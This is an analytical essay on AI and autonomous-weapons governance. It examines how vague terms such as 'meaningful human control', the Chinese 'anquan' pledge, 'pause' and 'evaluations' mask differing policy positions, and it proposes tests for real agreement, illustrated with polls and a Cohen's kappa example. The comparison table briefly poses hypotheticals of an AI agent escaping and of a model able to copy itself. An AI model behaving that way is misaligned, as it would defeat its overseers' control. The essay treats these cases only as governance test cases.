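*Bridging the Gap* bases much of its case for agreeing without shared reasons on timing. When a field is young, policymakers haven't settled on how to describe its problems, and Stix and Maas think this period is short. If experts spend it quarrelling in public, officials may come to treat them as rival interest groups. As a warning, they cite the 2003 dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology. They contrast this with a group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, stayed in contact with American officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited the systems.

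Stix and Maas want people to agree on what to do without settling their reasons. Defenders of a vague term would leave the action unsettled too. The argument from timing supports that less well, because the missile scientists succeeded partly by agreeing on concrete policy goals.

Diplomats defend vague wording more directly. They use the term *constructive ambiguity* for wording that each side can accept because each can read it in its own way. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text can be read as meaning all the territories or only some, while the French text is easier to read as meaning all of them. A resolution that settled the question would probably have failed. The ambiguous resolution later became a basis for the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, although governments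 still disagree about how much land the resolution covers.

The political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Henry Cox describe something similar in domestic politics. They use the term *coalition magnets* for ideas that groups with different goals can all support. "Sustainability" is one of their examples. An environmental group can take it to mean using less, and a company lasting growth. They say such an idea also needs people who promote it and show each group why it should join.

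If these arguments are right, a vague term can bring together people who would never have met to discuss a detailed text. By the time they have better evidence or face a deadline, they already have a place to negotiate and a public commitment that is awkward to abandon.

### What it can cost

One drawback is delay, because a government can say it is dealing with the problem while talks continue. Stix and Maas acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that two groups that rush to agree on policy X may end the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y.

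A vague term also lets people take credit without committing to anything, as executives could when they endorsed pacing. This makes the term less useful to everyone else, because an endorsement no longer shows who would accept a limit.

The most serious problem arises in an emergency, when the parties have to settle what the words mean with the least time and the most at stake. Whoever controls the weapon or the model will probably act on their own reading before anyone else can object.

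How much these drawbacks matter depends on the alternative. A vague text delays very little if the parties would otherwise have agreed on nothing. But if a smaller group was ready to adopt a specific rule, waiting for everyone else could delay that rule considerably.

### Rival readings of "meaningful human control"

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted such control over *individual attacks*, which is more specific than the slogan that became popular.

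The United States already had a different phrase in a 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, which requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates stress that "appropriate" deliberately sets no single threshold. A system that shoots down incoming drones might need less human input at the time than one hunting targets in a city. In March 2026 the delegates rejected "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

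Suppose that at noon a commander sends a drone to circle over a valley for six hours and attack any tank it finds. The valley has no civilians in it then, but at four o'clock the drone finds a tank beside a column of refugees and attacks. Did a human control the attack?

Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded how delegations approached such questions at a consultation in May 2025. For Human Rights Watch, the commander's decision at noon would not be enough, because a person has to weigh likely civilian harm at the time of the attack. Germany and Australia thought people could exercise most of the necessary control beforehand, so the answer would depend on whether six hours and that valley were sensible limits. Russia accepted that limits on targets, time and area were forms of human control, but wanted each state to choose its own.

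By then the diplomats' term was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Support for the term was a poor guide to what a country wanted. Australia supported it as a compromise and the United States opposed it, but both held that international law contains no separate duty of human control. Russia also opposed it, yet the limits it listed were much the same as those France wanted. Grouping the delegations by whether they supported the term would have put Australia with Austria, which wanted new law, and separated France from Russia.

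### How the term acquired details

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group began formal work on autonomous weapons in 2017 and agreed on eleven general principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties gave it the harder task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a *rolling text*, which he revised after each round of comments.

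The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the term a good deal of content. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should make sure that it can't significantly change its own mission without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. A human should assess the legal obligations. The commander in the example would therefore need a defensible reason for choosing six hours and a way to call the drone off.

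But the text had already become weaker in one important respect. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control. A year later, the text said that such control was "needed" and that states "should" ensure it. The remaining bans covered weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and using those weapons was already illegal.

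The draft lost more text in the final week, which ended early on 5 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he dropped a paragraph because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss because the paragraph had covered the manufacture of such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts, including references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. It blames Russia and the United States, among others.

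Even the position of the word "human" mattered. At the start of that week, Human Rights Watch urged states in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the last evening, Turkey's delegate discussed the phrase "control and human judgment", which leaves room for control by something other than a human. She said, according to a United Nations transcript, that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that this phrase created no new legal standard and that the work was not a step towards a binding treaty.

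The definition of an autonomous weapon held up better. On the same evening, the chair put on record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, so a government can't exempt a weapon by describing it as a surveillance drone. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. The drone over the valley is choosing from a class, so it would count as an autonomous weapon.

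| Part | What the drafting settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Weapon is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention | Which systems a later instrument might exclude |
| **Decider** | The state using the weapon, through its commanders and lawyers | Whether anyone outside that state can judge an attack |
| **Obligation** | Kinds of limit to set, and some way to stop the weapon | How many hours, how large an area, how many attacks |
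| **Enforcement** | States look into their own incidents | Inspections, penalties and whether any of this will be binding |

### The November conference

The treaty's members met for a review conference in November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

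Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference agreed instead that an expert group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. "Elaborate" is another case of constructive ambiguity, because it let Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, truthfully say that a treaty was still possible, and let Turkey accept the same mandate while opposing one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years", in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

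### Why some parts stayed empty

The term "human control" gained most of its content after 2023, when a group had a mandate to write a text and a deadline for finishing it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and delegates had to say which words they could accept. In the decade before that, governments could support or oppose human control without committing themselves to much.

The term's critics also pushed for more detail. At the 2025 consultation, the United States objected that countries understood "human control" differently and wanted a list of legal requirements and specific measures instead. Article 36 defended the term as an "overarching shorthand" but agreed that it needed specific rules to give it substance. South Korea, which found the term confusing, suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation.

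The details don't seem to have driven supporters away here, although Béland and Cox's account might lead one to expect that they would. During the March 2026 session, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). By September it was 76, of which 70 could vote because they were parties to the convention. A group of African states accounted for part of the March increase, so the wording may not have been the main reason for it. The increase is still some evidence that a coalition can survive once its members learn what they have agreed to.

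The parts of the term left undefined are the ones that would have let somebody overrule a military power. Russia was willing to discuss how people control weapons on the condition that the forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide", in its delegate's words in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The convention works by consensus, so Russia could insist on this. More drafting time is unlikely to fill these gaps, because Russia objects to any outside decider. Austria made a similar point in September when it said that another mandate for discussion wouldn't resolve the outstanding issues.

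States that want a binding rule could negotiate one outside the convention. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, notes that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years and that states banned cluster munitions in 2008 through a separate treaty. That treaty is binding, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also lack the countries whose weapons matter most, though it might put some pressure on them.

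Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could cover both, so the United States can make this change without altering its stated policy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

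A person in the loop may exercise little judgment. The Lieber Institute describes Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. Because a person approved the strikes, Lavender would apparently fall outside the diplomats' definition.

The phrase "meaningful human control" probably helped to produce the list of measures. By 2025 even opponents of the phrase accepted much of the list, so the phrase had perhaps become dispensable. But it seems less likely that governments would have started drafting without a campaign, and the campaign needed a short demand. The case for vagueness is much weaker when it comes to who decides whether a human was in control. Thirteen years after Article 36 introduced the phrase, a state that uses an autonomous weapon still judges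 this for itself.

### A Chinese pledge with two meanings

Translation can hide a disagreement that neither side meant to leave open. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. The Chinese word covers both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in protecting a network or a state. The official English version used "AI safety and security".

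Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. His colleague Matt Sheehan argues that *anquan* in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. If he is right, the word's breadth is useful because it lets officials add a new concern without announcing a change of policy.

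China Media Project, which quotes both men, objects that the word already had a more political meaning. In March 2025 China's internet regulator issued standards for AI *anquan* that had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Developers must test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards.

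China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts, while the third recommended some along with government-sponsored ones.

This is good evidence of what the regulator means by *anquan*, but weaker evidence about the pledge, since a company can censor answers about Taiwan and also test whether its model would help someone make a virus. Some of the 31 risks match international standards. Both readings also require *red-teaming*, which means testing whether difficult questions lead a model to give unsafe answers, but they differ on which answers are unsafe. A model that answered questions freely about Taiwan's democratization could pass an American company's safety tests and fail the Chinese ones.

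The regulator also enforces the political tests. No company can lawfully launch a public model in China until it has filed the model with the regulator and met its standards, whereas the pledge is only a promise. If a test for dangerous abilities competed with the political tests for staff and time, a company would have an obvious reason to put the political tests first.

The diplomats in Geneva knew that they disagreed about human control, but some readers of the English pledge may have misunderstood it, as Koch's prime ministers misunderstood each other. An American negotiator hoping to build on the pledge could ask the signatories which tests they run to see whether a model helps with biological weapons, and what result would make them hold back a model.

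## Tests that tell agreement on action from agreement on words

An American negotiator who asks the Chinese signatories what test result would make them hold back a model doesn't need to settle what *anquan* means. An analyst has five ways to test whether people who use the same word also agree on what to do. The analyst can ask them to restate their claim without the word, ask them about a fully specified proposal, compare their verdicts on the same hypothetical cases, check whether they endorse the same text, or look at what they have given up for the measure.

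### Restating the claim without the label

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a *method of elimination* for finding out whether an argument is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed term and see whether they still disagree. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If nobody may say "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because everyone agrees that the man passed north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never got behind it.

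The method is to ban the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that people still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If there is no such sentence, one concludes that the dispute was verbal. Chalmers also mentions merely verbal agreement, like that of Koch's prime ministers, and one can detect it the same way, by banning the shared label. If Rivera and Holt could not say "safety testing", they would have to explain what should happen to a model that fails, and their disagreement would appear at once. This works whether they had misunderstood each other or had known all along that they disagreed.

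Chalmers's *subscript gambit* is a shortcut for dealing with terms that people define differently. Suppose one supporter of "audits" means checking whether a company followed its own safety plan, and another means judging whether its model is safe. We can label these audit₁ and audit₂ and ask both people which audits the law should require. If both want audit₁ and only one wants audit₂, they agree on roughly what Illinois has enacted and disagree about whether the law should go further.

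The method can mislead when people replace one vague term with another, such as "making sure models are safe". Chalmers's remedy is to ban synonyms too and repeat the process. Eventually people may run out of simpler words. Someone who would stop a model if its risk were "unacceptable" may be unable to define that word further, and an example would then be more useful than a definition.

Chalmers also points out that some arguments about words are worth having, especially in law. Once "catastrophic risk" is in a statute, its meaning affects whether a company must report an incident, so the company's lawyers can't simply agree to use another phrase.

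### Asking about a fully specified proposal

Another test is to spell out what triggers a measure, who decides, what it requires, how it is enforced and what its downsides are likely to be, then ask people whether they still support it. A well-known expert survey left those details out. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 51 who replied, mostly from the labs, universities and civil society, rated up to 50 statements in a median time of 11 minutes.

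Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that labs should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and the other answered "I don't know". Forty-seven (92%) agreed that labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", while two disagreed and two were neutral. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* later gave the second figure as 93%, but the survey's own table supports 92%. Lab employees agreed less strongly with pausing than the others did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

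The statement on evaluations left open who would run the tests and whether a bad result would have any consequences. The one on pausing didn't specify what counted as "sufficiently" dangerous, who would judge that, how long the pause would last or what would end it. It was also unclear what "the development process" covered. In their scheme for coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett listed four things a developer should stop: training the model and similar ones, releasing them, giving people full access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. The 47 could include both experts who wanted only the first and experts who wanted all four.

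The survey also didn't specify when labs should start doing any of this. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement, but considered this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of popular ideas later. That is reasonable for a survey meant to find starting points, but the result can't show that 92% of experts would have supported any particular rule for pausing.

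Some of the other answers suggest where support would have fallen. Third-party audits had 98% support, but only 59% wanted to let researchers from other labs examine a model before release. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs had 96% support. For notice before the release of a powerful model, support was 73% if the lab had to notify a government and 42% if it had to notify other labs. Naming who gets the information can't fully explain the lower support, since the statement on accidents did that too. Perhaps experts were warier of telling someone who could still try to prevent the release. Few of them opposed even the least popular ideas. Only 13% disagreed with notifying other labs, and most of the others who didn't agree were neutral or unsure.

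### What recent polls add

Polls of the American public vary in how specific their questions are. In October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Neither question mentioned a particular measure or a trade-off.

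Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% of adults wanted some rules on AI safety and security, and 80% wanted to maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred speed, and the rest were unsure. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a similar result from that year's Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The prospect of slower development seems to have reduced support for rules only a little, but respondents didn't have to say which rules they meant.

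Mentioning China can change answers more. In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, although 50% still wanted limits. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China goes slower still, so a politician could cite either finding.

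People also disagree about who should be in charge, though the format of the question can exaggerate this. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach, but voters split over who should regulate AI: 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. With the voters who wanted no regulation, those answers add up to about 100%, so each person apparently had one choice. Gallup's respondents could choose more than one option, and 54% wanted the government to write the rules while 53% wanted companies to write them together, so some people must have accepted both. On who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. For building a coalition, it is more useful to know who people would accept in charge than who they would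 most prefer.

Survey answers also depend on the alternatives people are offered. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational and public–private oversight. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) offered a simpler choice between national and international regulation, and its American respondents had no clear preference.

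Lundgren and Tallberg ran a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features of a proposal at random to measure how much each one matters. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and was either national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint on a seven-point scale. This could mean that people would accept many kinds of regulation, or that they hadn't thought much about the differences.

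Two American polls asked about something close to Holt's licence. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reported that 89% of adults would require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89% would require an independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. So most people could support a power to block releases without having a view on who should judge a particular model.

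The most demanding questions are in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults. One proposal in the survey would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before general use. The government or an independent body it had verified would run the tests, and a program that failed would not be approved. Respondents read five arguments for and five against before deciding. Experts from each side had reviewed the material, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

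Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, but 79% still favoured the proposal. The most convincing objection was that the proposal would give federal bureaucrats too much power and let them build their own bias into the tests. Since 69% found that objection convincing and 79% favoured the proposal, at least 48% must have done both. Support was almost as high for audits of programs already in use (78%) and for making companies tell the government on request how they trained a program (74%).

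This is good evidence that the public can still support a release gate after a fairly serious debate. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a biased loan program and a model that can help make a virus raise different problems. The proposal also didn't specify a penalty or what would happen if the tests ran late.

Detailed questions can mislead in other ways. Respondents may give an opinion on something they had never considered, and they have nothing at stake when they answer. If they reject a four-part proposal, the analyst can't tell which part they objected to unless the survey varies the parts, as a conjoint experiment does.

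### Comparing verdicts on the same cases

Hypothetical cases help when people accept the same text but might apply it differently. The analyst writes the cases in advance, gives them to each person separately and asks what must happen in each one. Suppose a developer's new model fails a test for dangerous hacking abilities. Experts who agreed with the 2023 statement on pausing could answer four questions:

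1. Must the developer stop training this model?
2. Must it restrict access to a similar model that customers already use?
3. Must a rival stop training a similar model?
4. Must researchers hold back a paper that explains how the ability arose?

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the answer is yes in all four cases. Someone who wanted only the developer to stop training would answer yes in the first case and no in the others. The two positions would agree on one case in four, or 25% if all the cases count equally.

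Cases can also reveal agreement. They might do so for Australia and the United States, which disagreed about the phrase "human judgement and control" but not about existing law.

As with the overlap measure, the result depends on which cases the analyst lists, so it helps to include both easy and borderline ones and to let each party add a few. Officials may also refuse to answer, or may promise to stop a model in a hypothetical emergency without the shareholder pressure they would face in a real one.

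### Looking for endorsement of exact text

An analyst can use a bill, contract or treaty to check whether people support the same written duties. The analyst should record which version each party endorsed, what amendments it asked for and whether it attached any reservations. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in 2023 OpenAI called for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox that the company's calls for regulation always had a qualifier, such as a threshold that excluded everything it already sold. An analyst who recorded only that OpenAI favoured "regulation" would have missed the duties it opposed, which its requested amendments would have shown. OpenAI's proposals have changed since then, so this example is not evidence of its current views.

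Endorsing a text can show agreement only on what the text specifies, and a text like the White House Accord leaves a lot unspecified. People may also endorse a text because it asks for nothing they don't already do, or because they expect the alternative to be worse, as the sponsors of New York's law probably did. A refusal can also mislead, since someone may support nine clauses and reject the document because of the tenth.

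### Looking for costly action

When people give something up for a measure, that is evidence that their agreement is sincere. The analyst needs to find out what they gave up, whether anyone outside can confirm it, and what they would have done otherwise. Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's temporary halt are examples, though outsiders can check little about either.

Whether a company makes sacrifices for a safety measure is a better test for confirming its support than for ruling it out. A company that would pause only if its rivals did may sincerely want a joint pause and still keep training until they agree to one. A sacrifice can also have another motive, such as protecting trade secrets. And it shows support only for the company's own version of the measure, which others may not want. Anthropic's delay of its own training run, for example, didn't show that it would accept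 a limit designed by OpenAI.

### Coding proposals and checking the coders

To compare dozens of proposals systematically, researchers first write a codebook with a question for each part, such as "Does this text let an outside body stop a release?", and rules for doubtful cases. Two people then read every text separately and record their answers with the passages that support them. The options should include "unset" so that coders don't have to guess. The coders should discuss their differences only after someone has measured how often they agreed.

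Simple percentages can make coders look more reliable than they are, since two people will agree on some texts by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two coders read 20 proposals, each clear enough to answer yes or no to whether an outside body can stop a release.

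| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 6 | 2 |
| **Coder A: no** | 2 | 10 |

The two coders agree on 16 of the 20 texts, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each answered yes to 8 texts (40%) and no to 12 (60%). By chance, they would both answer yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both answer no 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. That is well above chance, but the four disputed texts are a good reason to improve the codebook before relying on the results.

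Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose both coders answered no to 16 of 20 texts, and each answered yes to two that the other coded no. They would still agree 80% of the time, but *p*ₑ would be 0.82 and kappa would be about −0.11. This could easily happen with AI proposals, because few of them let anyone stop a release. It is therefore best to publish the whole table along with kappa.

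A high kappa means that two coders read the proposals the same way, but the proposals may still disagree with each other. For example, the coders could agree perfectly that Rivera's plan has no outside decider and Holt's has one. A low kappa may mean that the coders were careless or that a text is ambiguous. If the text is ambiguous, "unset" is probably the right code.

### How six labels compare

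The table applies the five tests to the main labels. The second column uses only the polls described above, so it shows what American adults think, while the last two columns mostly concern companies and their leaders.

| Label | Restated without the label | Specified proposal | Hypothetical case | Exact text | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Informing the public, or informing the state | 89% would require companies to publish test results | An agent escapes: supporters differ on whether the public must hear | Three similar state laws, all backed by Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic published sensitive loss figures |
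| Evaluations | Running tests, or letting someone act on them | 80% would let the government block a risky system | A model fails a biological test: most proposals would still allow its release | Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans differ on who can stop a release | Developers give CAISI models with safeguards removed |
| Outside evaluators | Checking compliance, or investigating freely | 89% would require independent review before release | An engineer reports a lapse: what evaluators may publish varies by company | Six executives signed the Accord, which leaves access unset | Anthropic gave METR broad access; OpenAI's pilots are narrower |
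| Compute governance | Six policies with no action in common | No poll above covers it | A model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations: some thresholds cover it and others don't | Amodei and OpenAI back the same three chip bills | Hard to apply, because the law forces chipmakers to give up sales |
| Pause | Stopping now, or stopping after a warning | No poll above covers a specific trigger | A model may be able to copy itself: no shared duty to stop | No leading US AI chief executive signed the 2025 statement | OpenAI paused a training run but chose when to restart |
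| Pacing | Building tools, delaying work or accepting a limit | 80% prefer rules to speed, but no limit was specified | A much better model with good safeguards: one plan requires a wait and the other doesn't | 1,386 employees asked for tools, not a slowdown | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks |

All six labels cover more than one policy. For five of them, much of the disagreement is about who makes a decision and whether a company has to obey it. Compute governance is different because its supporters may have unrelated aims, such as helping universities or holding back China.

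Transparency does best on these tests. Three states have written many of the same duties into law, and at least one frontier developer supported all three laws. A pause does worst, because its supporters disagree about whether to wait for a warning, and the company that gets the warning may have no duty to stop. Evaluations and outside evaluators are in between, since companies already allow some outside testing but keep most of the decisions.

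Two tests can give different results for the same label. Restating "compute governance" reveals no common action, but Anthropic and OpenAI support the same three bills on chips. Both results are correct because the companies agree on those bills but not on everything the label covers. Recording their agreement under "chip export controls" would be more accurate.

On evaluations, the public strongly supports a power to block risky systems, but the two companies' plans differ on whether to create one. The polls may help predict whether voters would punish a legislator for supporting Holt's licence, but they can't show whether the companies would accept it.

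Agreement on pacing is harder to judge. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks, so its support is probably sincere, but its plan and OpenAI's would treat the same safe model differently. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but the case on which the plans differ matters more for judging whether the two companies could write a rule together.

### Do strict tests always find disagreement?

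A test for substantive agreement can be too strict, since an analyst who asks enough questions could probably find something that any two people disagree about. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and a strict enough test could count this as disagreement. But a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both, and few supporters of incident reporting would abandon either law over the difference.

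The sceptic is right that small differences can make agreement look weaker than it is. One remedy is to decide in advance which differences matter. A difference in deadlines might matter only if it would leave an agency unable to respond in time, while a difference over who can stop a dangerous model would nearly always matter.

The tests sometimes find agreement. Most people who heard the objections to testing decision-making AI still supported the testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the same chip bills. The tests would be less credible if they always found disagreement.

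It also helps to know how consistent people are with themselves. The University of Maryland found that support for two rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) changed by only a few percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Public opinion was stable, but individuals could have changed their minds in both directions. An analyst could check this by giving the same person the same cases twice, a few weeks apart. If Rivera's second answers match the first on 90% of cases and match Holt's on 85%, the two officials hardly disagree. If Rivera matches Holt on only 40%, Rivera's inconsistency can't explain the gap.
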